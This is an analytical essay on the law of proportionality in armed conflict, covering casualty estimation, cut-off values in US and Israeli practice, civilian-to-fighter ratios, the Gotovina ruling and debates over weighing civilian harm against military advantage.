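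The proportionality rule applies even to attacks that receive no formal estimate or only a quick one. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction exempts direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and many aircraft cannon from formal estimates, because the danger depends more on where the rounds land than on the size of the explosion. When time is short, aircrew or troops near the target may make a quick "field" estimate, which the instruction describes as a degraded form of the method.

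### Which harms the law counts

Whether a harm counts in the legal test does not depend on whether it appears on the worksheet. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Gillard (2018) argues that an attacker must count any civilian death, injury or damage that the attack would cause and that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could foresee.

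For the first condition, Gillard asks whether the harm would have happened without the attack. The one exception is harm that comes from someone else's conduct and not from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy shoots prisoners in revenge for a strike, the attacker need not count those deaths. But the attacker must count civilians whom the enemy has forced to stand beside the target, since the bomb itself would kill them. The attacker must also count deaths that follow a strike on a water plant in a country under sanctions, because the bomb causes the damage, even though the sanctions may prevent repairs.

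The number of steps between the explosion and the harm does not matter. A strike that damages a power station may stop the water treatment works and so cause an outbreak of disease. Gillard would count the outbreak if each step was foreseeable. The treaty requires the military advantage, but not the harm, to be "direct".

Experts drafting a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on whether such knock-on effects count, and some have proposed excluding harm that is too "remote". Gillard replies that nobody has explained what "remote" means, and the wording of the treaty supports her. Long chains of events are hard to forecast, which is the practical objection to counting such harm, but on her account this affects only how much weight the harm gets.

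Suppose a strike on an electricity substation would endanger nobody nearby, so the worksheet shows zero. But the strike has an 80% chance of stopping the pumps that supply 50,000 people, and a month without clean water would kill one in 5,000 of them, or ten people. The expected toll is therefore eight deaths. A planner might halve this to four by assuming an even chance of quick repairs. Gillard would let planners consider foreseeable repairs but would rarely give them much weight, because war is too unpredictable. She gives even less weight to the hope that aid agencies will step in, and finds it perverse to use expected relief to justify causing more harm.

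Damage to a water plant is also more serious if earlier strikes have already disabled the others. Gillard does not count having to flee as incidental harm in itself, but she gives the destruction of homes more weight than the destruction of business premises because it displaces people. She counts disease as injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. To estimate harm in line with this account of the law, a force would need public-health and engineering forecasts as well as blast calculations.

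### What "expected" means

Even when the list of harms is complete, uncertainty remains. An estimate of 12 casualties for the night strike could describe quite different situations. For simplicity, we assume every casualty is a death.

| What the staff knows | Possible deaths | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who is on the affected floors | 12 for certain | 12 | 12 |
| The families have either fled or taken in relatives | Even chance of 0 or 24 | 12 | 24 |
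| There may be ammunition in the basement | 90% chance of 8, 10% chance of 48 | 12 | 48 |

A commander might consider 12 civilian deaths acceptable in a strike on this command post, but 24 excessive. If told only the average, the commander would approve the strike in all three situations, even though in the second it would have an even chance of killing 24 people.

The range also shows which precautions are worth taking. In the second situation, a few hours of surveillance might establish whether the families have gone. If the force then attacks only when the floors are empty, it kills no civilians and can still carry out the strike half the time. In the third, the useful precaution is finding out about the ammunition. In the first, more surveillance would change nothing. Gillard points out that the duty to do everything feasible to verify an attack covers its proportionality as well as its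 target, so a staff that sees only "12" may miss a step the law requires.

Gillard says that the treaty's word "expected" does not imply any particular degree of certainty. In her view, any reasonably foreseeable harm counts, and its likelihood affects only how much weight it gets. The commander in the ammunition case therefore could not consider only the most likely outcome, 8 deaths, and ignore a one-in-ten chance of killing 48 people.

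At the other extreme, planners could use the worst outcome they can imagine. That would forbid a great many attacks, since almost any strike could go disastrously wrong. It also fits poorly with a rule based on what people can reasonably foresee.

The average is a more plausible reading of "expected". It counts unlikely harms but gives them less weight, as Gillard recommends. However, she does not say that the weight must be exactly proportional to the probability, and she doubts that either side of the comparison can be mathematically precise. A reasonable commander may think a 10% chance of killing 48 people is worse than the certain loss of five, even though the averages are nearly equal. It seems best to read "expected" as covering the whole range of foreseeable outcomes and their likelihoods. The average is a useful summary, but a commander should see the range as well.

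Averages work better for a whole campaign. Over 100 strikes like the one in the second situation, the total would probably be fairly close to 1,200 deaths, because strikes that killed more people than average would largely be offset by strikes that killed fewer. That helps a government estimate how many civilians its plans would kill, but the proportionality rule applies to each attack.

### Comparing estimates with results

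Outsiders can rarely check an estimate against what happened. Gillard found it extremely difficult to obtain details of actual attacks, which are often classified. Much of the public evidence comes from CNA, whose analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians.

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the incidents in which US forces in Afghanistan harmed civilians, the troops had attacked civilians they misidentified as targets. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. Where the target was genuine, most of the harm was unanticipated. Sometimes staff had missed people inside a building, civilians had arrived after the estimate, the weapon had missed, or there was a secondary explosion. Passers-by entering the area unnoticed were one of the leading causes of harm in recent US operations, and the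 standard estimate leaves them out, among others.

The analysts looked only at incidents in which civilians came to harm, so their finding does not show how accurate the estimates are overall. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, expects no civilian casualties in any of them, and harms civilians in 20. All of the harm is unanticipated, but the estimates are correct for 98% of the strikes. Measuring accuracy would require the estimates and results for all 1,000 strikes.

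Lewis and Ilachinski say that nobody calibrates the models against operational results, but the Pentagon told Defense Daily that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. The two statements may concern different parts of the method. The instruction says that its technical data come from weapons tests, computer models and observations in combat, so the figures for blast and fragments may well improve with experience, but that would not correct a table with the wrong number of people per apartment.

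An estimate of civilian harm that is too low can lead a commander to approve an excessive attack, while one that is too high can block a lawful attack or push the force towards an option that is more dangerous to civilians. A speaker quoted in Defense Daily argued that recalibrating the model would give commanders more freedom where it overestimates the danger and correct the error where it underestimates it.

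To learn from its results, a force has to measure the same harms before and after a strike. Suppose planners estimate eight casualties, and the strike kills five people and injures six others. The estimate was too low, but it would look too high if investigators reported only the deaths. The comparison is also misleading if the investigators include passers-by whom the estimate left out. If neither the planners nor the investigators count deaths from dirty water, the record will not show that the force overlooked them.

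A correct total can also hide errors. An analyst might predict 10 casualties by assuming that 20 people are present and half of them will be killed or injured. If only 10 people were present and all of them were killed or injured, the total would be right but both assumptions would be wrong, and the analyst's estimate for the next building could be far off. Investigators therefore need to record how many people were present, not just how many were killed or injured. Aerial video may not be enough, because a family hidden inside a house before the strike may also be hidden under the rubble afterwards.

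Even simple record-keeping has helped. International forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, initially to answer outside allegations, and CNA's analysts then used the records to look for patterns. Lewis and Ilachinski say that the resulting changes reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year. In January 2011 the analysts noticed the rate of harm rising in several types of operation. Headquarters changed its procedures and the rate fell again. Other things also change in a war, so the new rules may not account for all of the reduction.

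Troops in Afghanistan had stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few of the shots had hurt civilians. The analysts also found from the records that this change increased civilian harm overall, because the troops had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers before firing at them.

### Software meant to protect civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski make a strong case for better tools. If many civilians die because people miss something, software that detects it could save lives without having to judge what is excessive. They recommend starting with four functions. Software could detect people entering the target area while the operator concentrates on the target. It could compare the images used for the casualty estimate with recent ones and flag changes, such as extra cars outside a house. It could warn that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the force was originally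 following. It could also recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, and Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

A false alarm from these tools usually does less harm than an error by software that identifies targets. Suppose passers-by are present but unnoticed in 20 of 1,000 strikes, and an alarm detects 80% of these cases but also sounds by mistake in 10% of the others. It would sound 114 times, and only 16 of those alarms would be correct. That record would be unacceptable for software that nominates people for attack, but here a false alarm usually means a short delay, while a correct one may prevent a death. The alarm must still sound early enough for the crew to stop the attack or divert the weapon, and crews who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

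There is also a legal argument for such tools. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the view that the duty of constant care includes trying to use new technology, such as AI, to give planners more information. Marguiles also notes a US Air Force inspector general's finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021.

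The evidence that AI would work is weaker than the evidence that it is needed. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed a strike in Kabul and found that several of their proposed functions might have helped, but it is easier to choose the right tool once the mistake is known. They also matched 26 ways of protecting civilians with 33 types of AI application, using their own judgement of which would be useful. They do not think that AI suits open-ended tasks such as finding a different way to carry out a mission. CNA's later publication, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, groups the causes of harm into 12 pathways, which gives developers more specific problems to work on, but it does not test any solutions.

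In 2025 Palantir demonstrated software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The search always includes the no-strike list. Users can add other sources, such as phone locations or aid workers' reports, and choose the search radius and the number of checks. The US Air Force uses a related Palantir application with optional AI that scans images and documents for signs of civilians. The article gives no figures for how many civilians these tools find or miss.

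In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada ran a test with a different aim. It tried an AI tool that gives real-time recommendations to teams attacking targets at short notice, which was meant to reduce their mental workload and speed up the process. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told the magazine that this speed is in tension with checking thoroughly for civilians. A force could use the time saved to check more carefully or to attack more targets. If a tool halves the harm per strike and the force then carries out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half.

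David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes the tools but doubts they would be useful in a war with China. American forces might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and he expects many of them to be far from civilians. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that striking at that pace would put civilians at much greater risk, and that jamming could send weapons off course. Deptula may be right that a method designed for a handful of strikes a day would not work at that scale. That seems a reason to automate some of the checking, since the duty to take feasible precautions would still apply.

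### The American civilian-harm programme

In January 2022, the US defence secretary ordered a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that could have addressed many of these problems. The defence department issued it that August. According to CERL's *2024 CHMR AP Conference Report* (2025), the plan was meant to protect civilians better, for moral and strategic reasons. Its subjects included leadership, personnel and doctrine.

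The programme has since lost much of its capacity. In 2025 the Trump administration sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian harm. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the centre could not be closed unless Congress changed the law requiring it to exist. But the law did not protect the wider workforce of civilian-harm specialists, and most of them had gone by the time of the Minab strike. American commands can still estimate casualties before a strike, but they have far fewer people to check those estimates afterwards.

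## Fixed numbers: casualty limits, ratios and distances

Some armed forces give commanders a preset number to compare with the casualty estimate when deciding whether to accept the expected harm from a strike. The best known is the casualty cut-off value, which American forces called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). A strike expected to kill more civilians than this number needs higher approval.

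In the apartment case, the staff expects 12 casualties from the night strike and three from the noon strike. A local commander with a limit of 10 could approve the noon strike but would have to ask a superior about the night strike. With a limit of 15, the commander could approve either. Raising the limit changes who judges whether 12 casualties would be excessive. It cannot change whether they would be, because the families and the command post are the same under either limit. Raising the limit also removes one reason to prefer the noon strike, which was quicker to approve under the lower limit.

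### Who may approve a strike

Under the 2009 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president or the defence secretary sets the thresholds and decides what each commander may approve, through rules of engagement and other policy guidance. Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when and how it may fight, and they reflect politics and strategy as well as law. The Joint Chiefs' briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) classes a target as "sensitive" if the expected harm exceeds a preset threshold, and reserves the decision on such targets for the president or the defence secretary.

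The briefing also notes that in Afghanistan the approval rules depended on which country's aircraft would carry out the strike. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) reports that coalition members set different cut-off values, and that Britain and some other European states tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the United States did. An identical strike could therefore need a senior general's approval in one air force but not in another. The proportionality rule binds all these states alike, so the limits cannot have been statements of what the rule permits.

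A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* said the value sets which level of commander must decide, based on the number of expected deaths. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) instead described it as the number of innocent people each command "is authorized to kill". The official's version is closer to the written rules, but those rules make the two descriptions easy to confuse. The last of the Joint Chiefs' five questions for planners covers, in a single sentence, both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. An officer who checks only the level of command has not made the legal judgement about whether the harm is excessive.

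### From Kandahar to Mosul

By 2011, the name "cut-off values" was in use and American forces had been working with numerical limits for most of a decade, although some accounts say that the United States introduced them that year. The campaign group Human Rights Watch reports that allied governments reviewed targets with a high likelihood of civilian casualties in the Kosovo war of 1999, but it mentions no number.

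Defense Daily traces the numbers to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. Its main source is Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who ran the operations cell for Predator drones at the time. A Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving a house in Kandahar. General Charles Wald wanted to attack, but a lawyer at US Central Command objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten explained that if the limit was six and four people were present, a commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down.

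Human Rights Watch reported in 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to authorise strikes on any target where more than 30 civilian casualties were expected. WBUR (2016) cites leaked American documents for the same figure. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, gave a slightly lower threshold. In an interview quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, he said that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", while 30 required asking Rumsfeld or President Bush.

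The limits later varied with the target. Gersten told Defense Daily that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30 and a low-level commander typically zero. For much of the war against Islamic State, most targets had a value of zero, which meant that a commander who expected even one civilian death had to ask for approval, though the strike could still be allowed. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the limits were loosened in April 2016, while Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year, so they may have been loosened more than once.

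It is unclear how much the need for higher approval restrained anyone. In Iraq in 2003, commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and received approval for all of them, according to Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*. When Gersten later asked General Lloyd Austin for permission to go to 15, Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". These approvals don't show that the limits had no effect, because a staff that expects a refusal may drop or redesign a strike before it reaches the senior officer. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners for Iraq had started with over 11,000 aim points, discarded many and reduced the danger at others. That left 24 to 28 targets with high estimates, and they hit 20 of them. (This is fewer than the 50 strikes in Dawn's account, perhaps because the official was counting only targets chosen before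 the war.) Measuring the limit's effect would require a record of the strikes that staffs changed or abandoned because of it.

A casualty limit also depends on the casualty estimate it is applied to. American forces launched 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians. A Pentagon source told the group that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was too little time.

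In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. If the staff expects no civilian deaths, even a casualty limit of zero does not send a strike to a higher commander.

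### Why the Pentagon dropped the values

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had found them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, also thought they had served little purpose, because nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual deaths. His targeting work on Iraq in 2003 had relied on old census figures.

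Others regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that a limit forces a military to discuss, before it enters a new theatre, what civilian harm it will accept. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that civilian harm falls when commanders have a limit of one or five and rises when they have more latitude. He gave Defense Daily no figures, and the intensity of the fighting could explain some of the difference, since a force may set low limits in quiet periods and raise them for an assault on a city. But David Deptula, a retired general, argued that the zero limit had backfired by giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

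No other number officially replaced the cut-off values. Garlasco said their replacement was civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and compensation. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan takes this approach and, as Lattimer notes, does not mention cut-off values. This approach can address causes of harm that a limit cannot, such as failing to notice a family or relying on an outdated photograph. But it needs specialists, and the American military has since lost most of them. Rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether some commands still use numerical limits under another name.

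### Reported limits in Gaza

Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, the main public source on Lavender, also described casualty limits. His sources said that early in the war the Israeli army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes one of them as saying that officers could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, and kill 20 civilians in doing so, "even without special permission".

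The New York Times reported a similar limit in December 2024, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to the newspaper, an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely ten or more. The army also capped the number of civilians it could endanger each day at 500, then lifted the cap two days later. In November 2023, it halved the 20-civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

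The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said it had always followed the law. In response to the +972 article, it said officers assess the expected advantage and harm for each target and do not attack when the harm would be excessive. It has not published its limits.

In The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, Geoffrey Corn and Charles Wald, the general who wanted to attack Mullah Omar in 2001, give a fuller defence. They accept that the army let lower-level commanders approve more dangerous strikes, but deny that this shows indifference to civilians. Commanders did not have to reach the limit, they argue, and the Times did not count the strikes that commanders could have approved but cancelled. Corn and Wald attribute the change to the scale of the campaign, in which about 100,000 troops faced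 35,000 to 40,000 fighters and commanders close to the fighting had to decide quickly.

The point about cancelled strikes is fair, although Corn and Wald do not say how many there were. But their own reason for having limits makes it harder to defend raising the limit from five to 20. They call a limit a precaution because it sends riskier decisions to commanders with more experience and better resources. By that reasoning, the increase removed the precaution from every strike with an estimate between six and 20. Senior officers may not have been able to review so many strikes, but showing this would take evidence of how many there were and how long a review took.

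Lattimer tries to infer the Israeli standard from a single strike. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft attacked a Hamas battalion commander and the tunnels under Jabalia, a refugee camp where the United Nations had registered over 110,000 people in 1.4 square kilometres. Airwars counted at least 126 dead civilians, 69 of them children. The army said it had struck the target it intended, and the craters were consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, so Lattimer argues that the planners must have expected a very high toll. He puts the gap between Israeli and Anglo-American tolerance at "several orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, since the toll was about eight times the 15 that Gersten considered high and about four times the limit of 30 for bin Laden. The difference is still large, but it does not settle whether the strike was lawful, because the American limits were policy rather than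 law.

### Threshold or allowance

Corn and Wald note that an attack below the limit may be disproportionate and one above it may be lawful. Dorsey argues that a limit can act as an anchor, a first number that pulls later judgements towards it. A commander who may accept 20 deaths without seeking approval might see 12 as a low figure, whatever the target's military value. Staff may then treat the limit as an allowance and have less reason to look for an option that would reduce the expected deaths from 12 to three. Lattimer describes a similar worry, that a limit obscures the duty to avoid or minimise harm, which applies even when expected deaths are below the limit.

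A limit per strike also doesn't cap the total number of deaths. Under a limit of ten, a hundred strikes with nine expected deaths each would kill about 900 people without a single referral. Lattimer recalls the phrase "death by a thousand proportional strikes" being used to describe the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

Gersten's account of the 2001 conference gives Dorsey some support. If the number was meant to let a commander overrule a lawyer's objection, then from the start it did more than send hard cases up the chain of command. Gersten thought it was a mistake to try to quantify proportionality in the confusion of war.

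Dorsey places the limits in a longer history of American attempts to manage war by numbers, going back to Vietnam. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, introduced in 1967, American advisers graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets each month, from A for the most secure to E, with V for those under Viet Cong control. A computer turned the grades into a measure of progress. Many grades were subjective, and officials who wanted to show progress had a reason to inflate them. The comparison is loose, because the system tracked control of territory and did not authorise attacks, but cut-off values create a similar temptation. A staff with a limit of 10 and an estimate of 12 could choose a smaller weapon or assume that fewer people live on each floor. Either might bring the estimate down to nine, but only the smaller weapon would protect the residents.

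Strike records could show how often each of these things happens. Raising a limit should lead commanders to accept more harm for the same kind of target if limits work as anchors, but not if they only determine who decides. No armed force appears to have published records detailed enough to check this, so most of the evidence on anchoring comes from experiments in other settings.

### Ratios of civilians to fighters

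Governments and their critics also use numbers to judge whole campaigns. In December 2023, the Israeli army spokesman Jonathan Conricus called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive", according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025). The article acknowledges that he may have meant the war as a whole, since the law on self-defence has a separate proportionality test, but the IHL rule applies to each attack. Corn makes this point in The Cipher Brief's *'Rules of War' are Complicated, not only in Gaza* against critics who cite total deaths, and it also applies to officials who cite a favourable ratio.

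Suppose two forces each carry out 100 strikes and kill 100 fighters and 200 civilians. The first force kills one fighter and two civilians in every strike. The second kills one fighter and no civilians in each of 99 strikes, then one fighter and 200 civilians in the last. Both forces kill two civilians per fighter overall, but the second force's last strike would need a far stronger justification than any other strike.

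A ratio also counts every dead fighter as an equal gain, whether a general or a cook, and it depends on who is classed as a fighter. If a force kills 30,000 people and lists 10,000 of them as fighters, the ratio of civilians to fighters is two to one. If 3,000 of the listed fighters were civilians, it is about 3.3 to one. A high ratio can still be a reason to investigate. Corn accepts that a force's pattern of attacks may support an inference that it is not complying with the law.

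The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed a reading of the treaty that would build something like a ratio into the law. Sari describes and rejects this argument in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*. In Daniele's reading, civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. If planners expect to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives, the attack is indiscriminate and the proportionality rule does not apply. The night strike on the apartment block, with one command post and 12 expected casualties, would then be unlawful however important the command post was.

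Sari replies that harm is incidental when it is the "fortuitous and undesired consequence" of an attack on a military objective, however great the harm. He argues that Daniele's reading departs from the treaty and from what states do, and that armies could not apply it. Some of the states that negotiated *Additional Protocol I* opposed any proportionality rule because it would imply permission to kill civilians. Others replied that a total ban was unrealistic where soldiers and civilians were close together. After long discussion, the states tied the rule to the duty to take precautions and agreed on it in its present form.

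Sari has the better reading of the text. The treaty limits the amount of harm through the word "excessive", which would add much less if "incidental" already ruled out every attack that affected more civilians than military objectives. Daniele's test would also depend on how one counts objectives, since a command post with 20 officers could be one or 21. But "fortuitous" is a strange word for deaths that planners have predicted and accepted, and Lattimer more candidly calls proportionate killing deliberate. Sari's reading also makes the limit on civilian deaths depend entirely on what commanders judge excessive, so it will do little to reassure anyone who distrusts them.

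### The 200-metre standard

Judges have also tried to use a fixed distance. In *Prosecutor v. Gotovina*, the ICTY tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over the shelling of Knin and three other Serb-held towns in August 1995. To infer what the gunners had aimed at, the trial chamber measured how far the shells had landed from known military targets. It accepted that those within 200 metres of a target had been aimed at it. It treated more distant impacts, together with an order to put the towns under artillery fire, as evidence that the Croatian army had attacked the towns as a whole. In 2011 it sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

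The appeals chamber rejected the standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not linked it to any evidence. They had heard that wind, air temperature and other factors affect where a shell lands, yet they had applied the same distance in all four towns. The appeals judges acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two, and the majority did not say what distance would have been correct.

Whether a shell landing 200 metres from a target suggests that the crew aimed elsewhere depends on the gun's accuracy. If half of a gun's shells land within 60 metres of the aim point and the errors follow a normal distribution, only about one shell in 2,200 will miss by more than 200 metres. A dozen such misses among 1,000 shells would then be strong evidence that the crew had aimed elsewhere. If half the shells land within 120 metres, as might happen at longer range, about one in seven will miss by more than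 200 metres, so 140 such misses among 1,000 shells would be expected even if the crew had aimed at the target. A court could set a defensible margin for each gun and range, but only with evidence of how accurate the gun was in those conditions.

The trial chamber had also made a finding on proportionality. Croatian gunners had fired 12 shells at an apartment building in Knin where they believed they might hit Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb president. The trial judges accepted that hitting him could have brought a military advantage, but found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeals chamber objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed how much advantage the attack offered.

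## Why civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit

The tribunal's appeals judges raised the same objection in 2017 in *Prosecutor v. Prlić*. The trial judges had called the harm from shelling East Mostar excessive without determining what military advantage the attackers anticipated. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting in Quebec, describes both rulings. At the meeting, about 20 military, academic and government experts from 16 countries tried to settle what counts as an advantage, and then how a commander can compare it with civilian deaths.

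### How commanders assess military advantage

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on *Additional Protocol I* defines military advantage narrowly, as gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. The experts in Quebec used a wider definition that includes protecting one's own troops, diverting enemy rockets and making the enemy expose itself. But they agreed that the gain must be military, so a commander cannot count pushing the enemy to negotiate or lowering civilian morale.

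A target's value depends on how its loss would affect the enemy's future operations. When the target is the leader of an armed group, the commander has to consider how easily someone else could take over and whether the attacking force could exploit the confusion in the meantime. The leader's past deeds do not count toward the target's value.

The military value of a command post in an apartment block depends on the attacker's plans. Destroying it on Wednesday night could leave the enemy unable to respond to a river crossing on Thursday. If the attacker has postponed the crossing for a month, the enemy has time to set up another post, and the same strike achieves little. The expected harm to the families in the building is the same in both cases. A target list that gives every command post a fixed value would not reflect this difference.

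An attack can also damage the attacker's own cause. In a counter-insurgency, killing civilians may make the population less willing to share information about the enemy. One expert in Quebec thought that killing a particular commander could offer a large advantage in a conventional war but very little in a counter-insurgency, where the same civilian deaths might be excessive.

The military gain is also uncertain. If there is an even chance that an enemy general will be in the building, the experts would, according to Gisel, let the commander count the general's possible presence, but give it less weight than a confirmed one. Some would combine the size of the gain with its likelihood, but ignore any gain below a minimum likelihood, however large. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, treats the probability of success as a separate factor. He thinks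 commanders should be "very confident" of the expected results, and accept far less civilian harm when they are not. His example is the American attempts to kill Saddam Hussein in 2003, which relied on very unreliable information.

### One strike or the wider plan

Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared on ratifying the treaty that they would count the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. In the standard example, from 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais to make the Germans expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Most of the advantage came from the deception, which would have been left out if each bridge had been assessed on its own.

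The extent of the "whole" is less clear. *'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012) describes an American policy under which the advantage may go beyond the immediate tactical gain and may arise in the future. Wright, a former US military lawyer, thinks this conflicts with the ICRC commentary's narrower reading of "concrete and direct". Some writers would go further than the American policy and count the advantage of the whole campaign.

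The experts in Quebec wanted the attack to remain an operation with defined limits. Some stressed that a commander may count what a strike contributes to victory, but not the value of victory itself. One proposed a stricter test, in which the advantage must follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others rejected this test as reducing the analysis to "an exercise in metrics" and expected armed forces to resist it.

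Civilian harm must be counted over the same set of strikes as the military advantage. Suppose a force needs ten strikes to open a corridor through a town, and each will kill six civilians. If the staff credits every strike with the whole corridor but counts only that strike's six deaths, it uses the same gain ten times to justify 60 deaths. The ICRC has said that both sides need "the same scale", and van den Boogaard agrees that a commander who claims a strategic gain must also count the wider harm. The Lieber Institute essay *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* finds no basis in current law for adding up harm across several attacks or a campaign, though it accepts that one attack may consist of several strikes. These positions are compatible if the ten strikes form one attack, since the staff must then weigh all 60 deaths against the corridor.

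The judges in *Kupreškić* suggested that a series of borderline attacks might together break the law even if no single one clearly did. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the ICTY prosecutor was wary of this idea, replying that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating. NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 21 sorties. The committee saw no sign in these figures that the campaign aimed to cause substantial civilian casualties, but an average cannot show whether a particular attack was excessive.

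### The argument against calculation

The argument that no calculation can settle hard cases starts from the difference between civilian harm and military advantage. Military staffs count civilian casualties in people, but they might describe the enemy's loss of a command post as twelve hours of confusion or a better chance of crossing a river. The committee on the NATO bombing called these "unlike quantities and values" and said nobody can easily weigh innocent lives against the capture of a military objective.

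The law provides no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage like the one a market sets between dollars and euros. No treaty or court has said how many civilian deaths an hour of enemy confusion is worth. An Israeli military manual that Gisel quotes says there is no set formula for the weighing.

Calling civilian harm "excessive" is an evaluation. A thermometer can show that a room is at 30 degrees, but whether that is too hot depends on the room's use and what people will tolerate. Similarly, an estimate of 12 casualties does not show whether 12 is too many. Someone must first choose a standard, which is the hard part, before a calculation can be used to decide that.

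Lawyers have not agreed on a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. In April 2007, while training to deploy to Iraq, Wright asked a panel of an Israeli military lawyer, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that is "clearly unreasonable" or just "unreasonable". An attack causing harm that is unreasonable but not shocking would be lawful by the first standard and unlawful by the last. Wright concludes that nobody can define the term.

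An expert in Quebec recalled that during the drafting, the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested "excessive" when states were looking for an alternative to "proportionate", and that they kept it without much discussion. If so, the choice of word may mean less than Wells-Greco supposes.

The Lieber Institute essay argues that the proportionality rule is a test of excessiveness, not a balancing test. An attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians is not unlawful just because more civilians than combatants die. The essay quotes a Harvard manual on air warfare, which calls harm excessive when there is "a significant imbalance" between civilian harm and military advantage. The essay also rejects a suggestion in the ICRC commentary that extensive harm is always excessive.

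Van den Boogaard keeps the image of scales and argues that the attacker must hold back when they are roughly level. The ICRC commentary supports him, stating that civilians' interests should prevail where there is reason for hesitation. He points out that the treaty limits the advantage to what is "concrete and direct" but does not limit the harm in this way. He also argues that civilians already bear the risk of honest mistakes, faulty intelligence and weapons that malfunction, so it is only fair to decide close cases in their favour.

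The word "excessive" fits the essay's reading better, because it normally means more than a slight surplus. But requiring a large imbalance brings the rule close to the stricter criminal standard of "clearly excessive", whereas van den Boogaard's approach keeps the two standards distinct. A program designed to recommend attacking when harm and advantage are judged equal relies on one side of this dispute.

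### Whether a child's life weighs more

Civilian harm has no single unit either, because it includes deaths, injuries and damage to property. The experts in Quebec agreed that lives count for more than objects. They expected any commander to destroy 30 shops if that would spare ten civilians. They disagreed about whether some exceptional loss of property could ever outweigh one life. They valued objects by their usefulness to civilians, so they ranked a school above a shop, and a building that houses six families above the same building housing two.

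Several experts said that in law "a life is a life", regardless of the person's age or side. One suggested an exception for medical staff, because they save others, but most of the rest were sceptical. They feared that if the law let some civilians count for more, someone would argue that others, such as ethnic minorities, counted for less.

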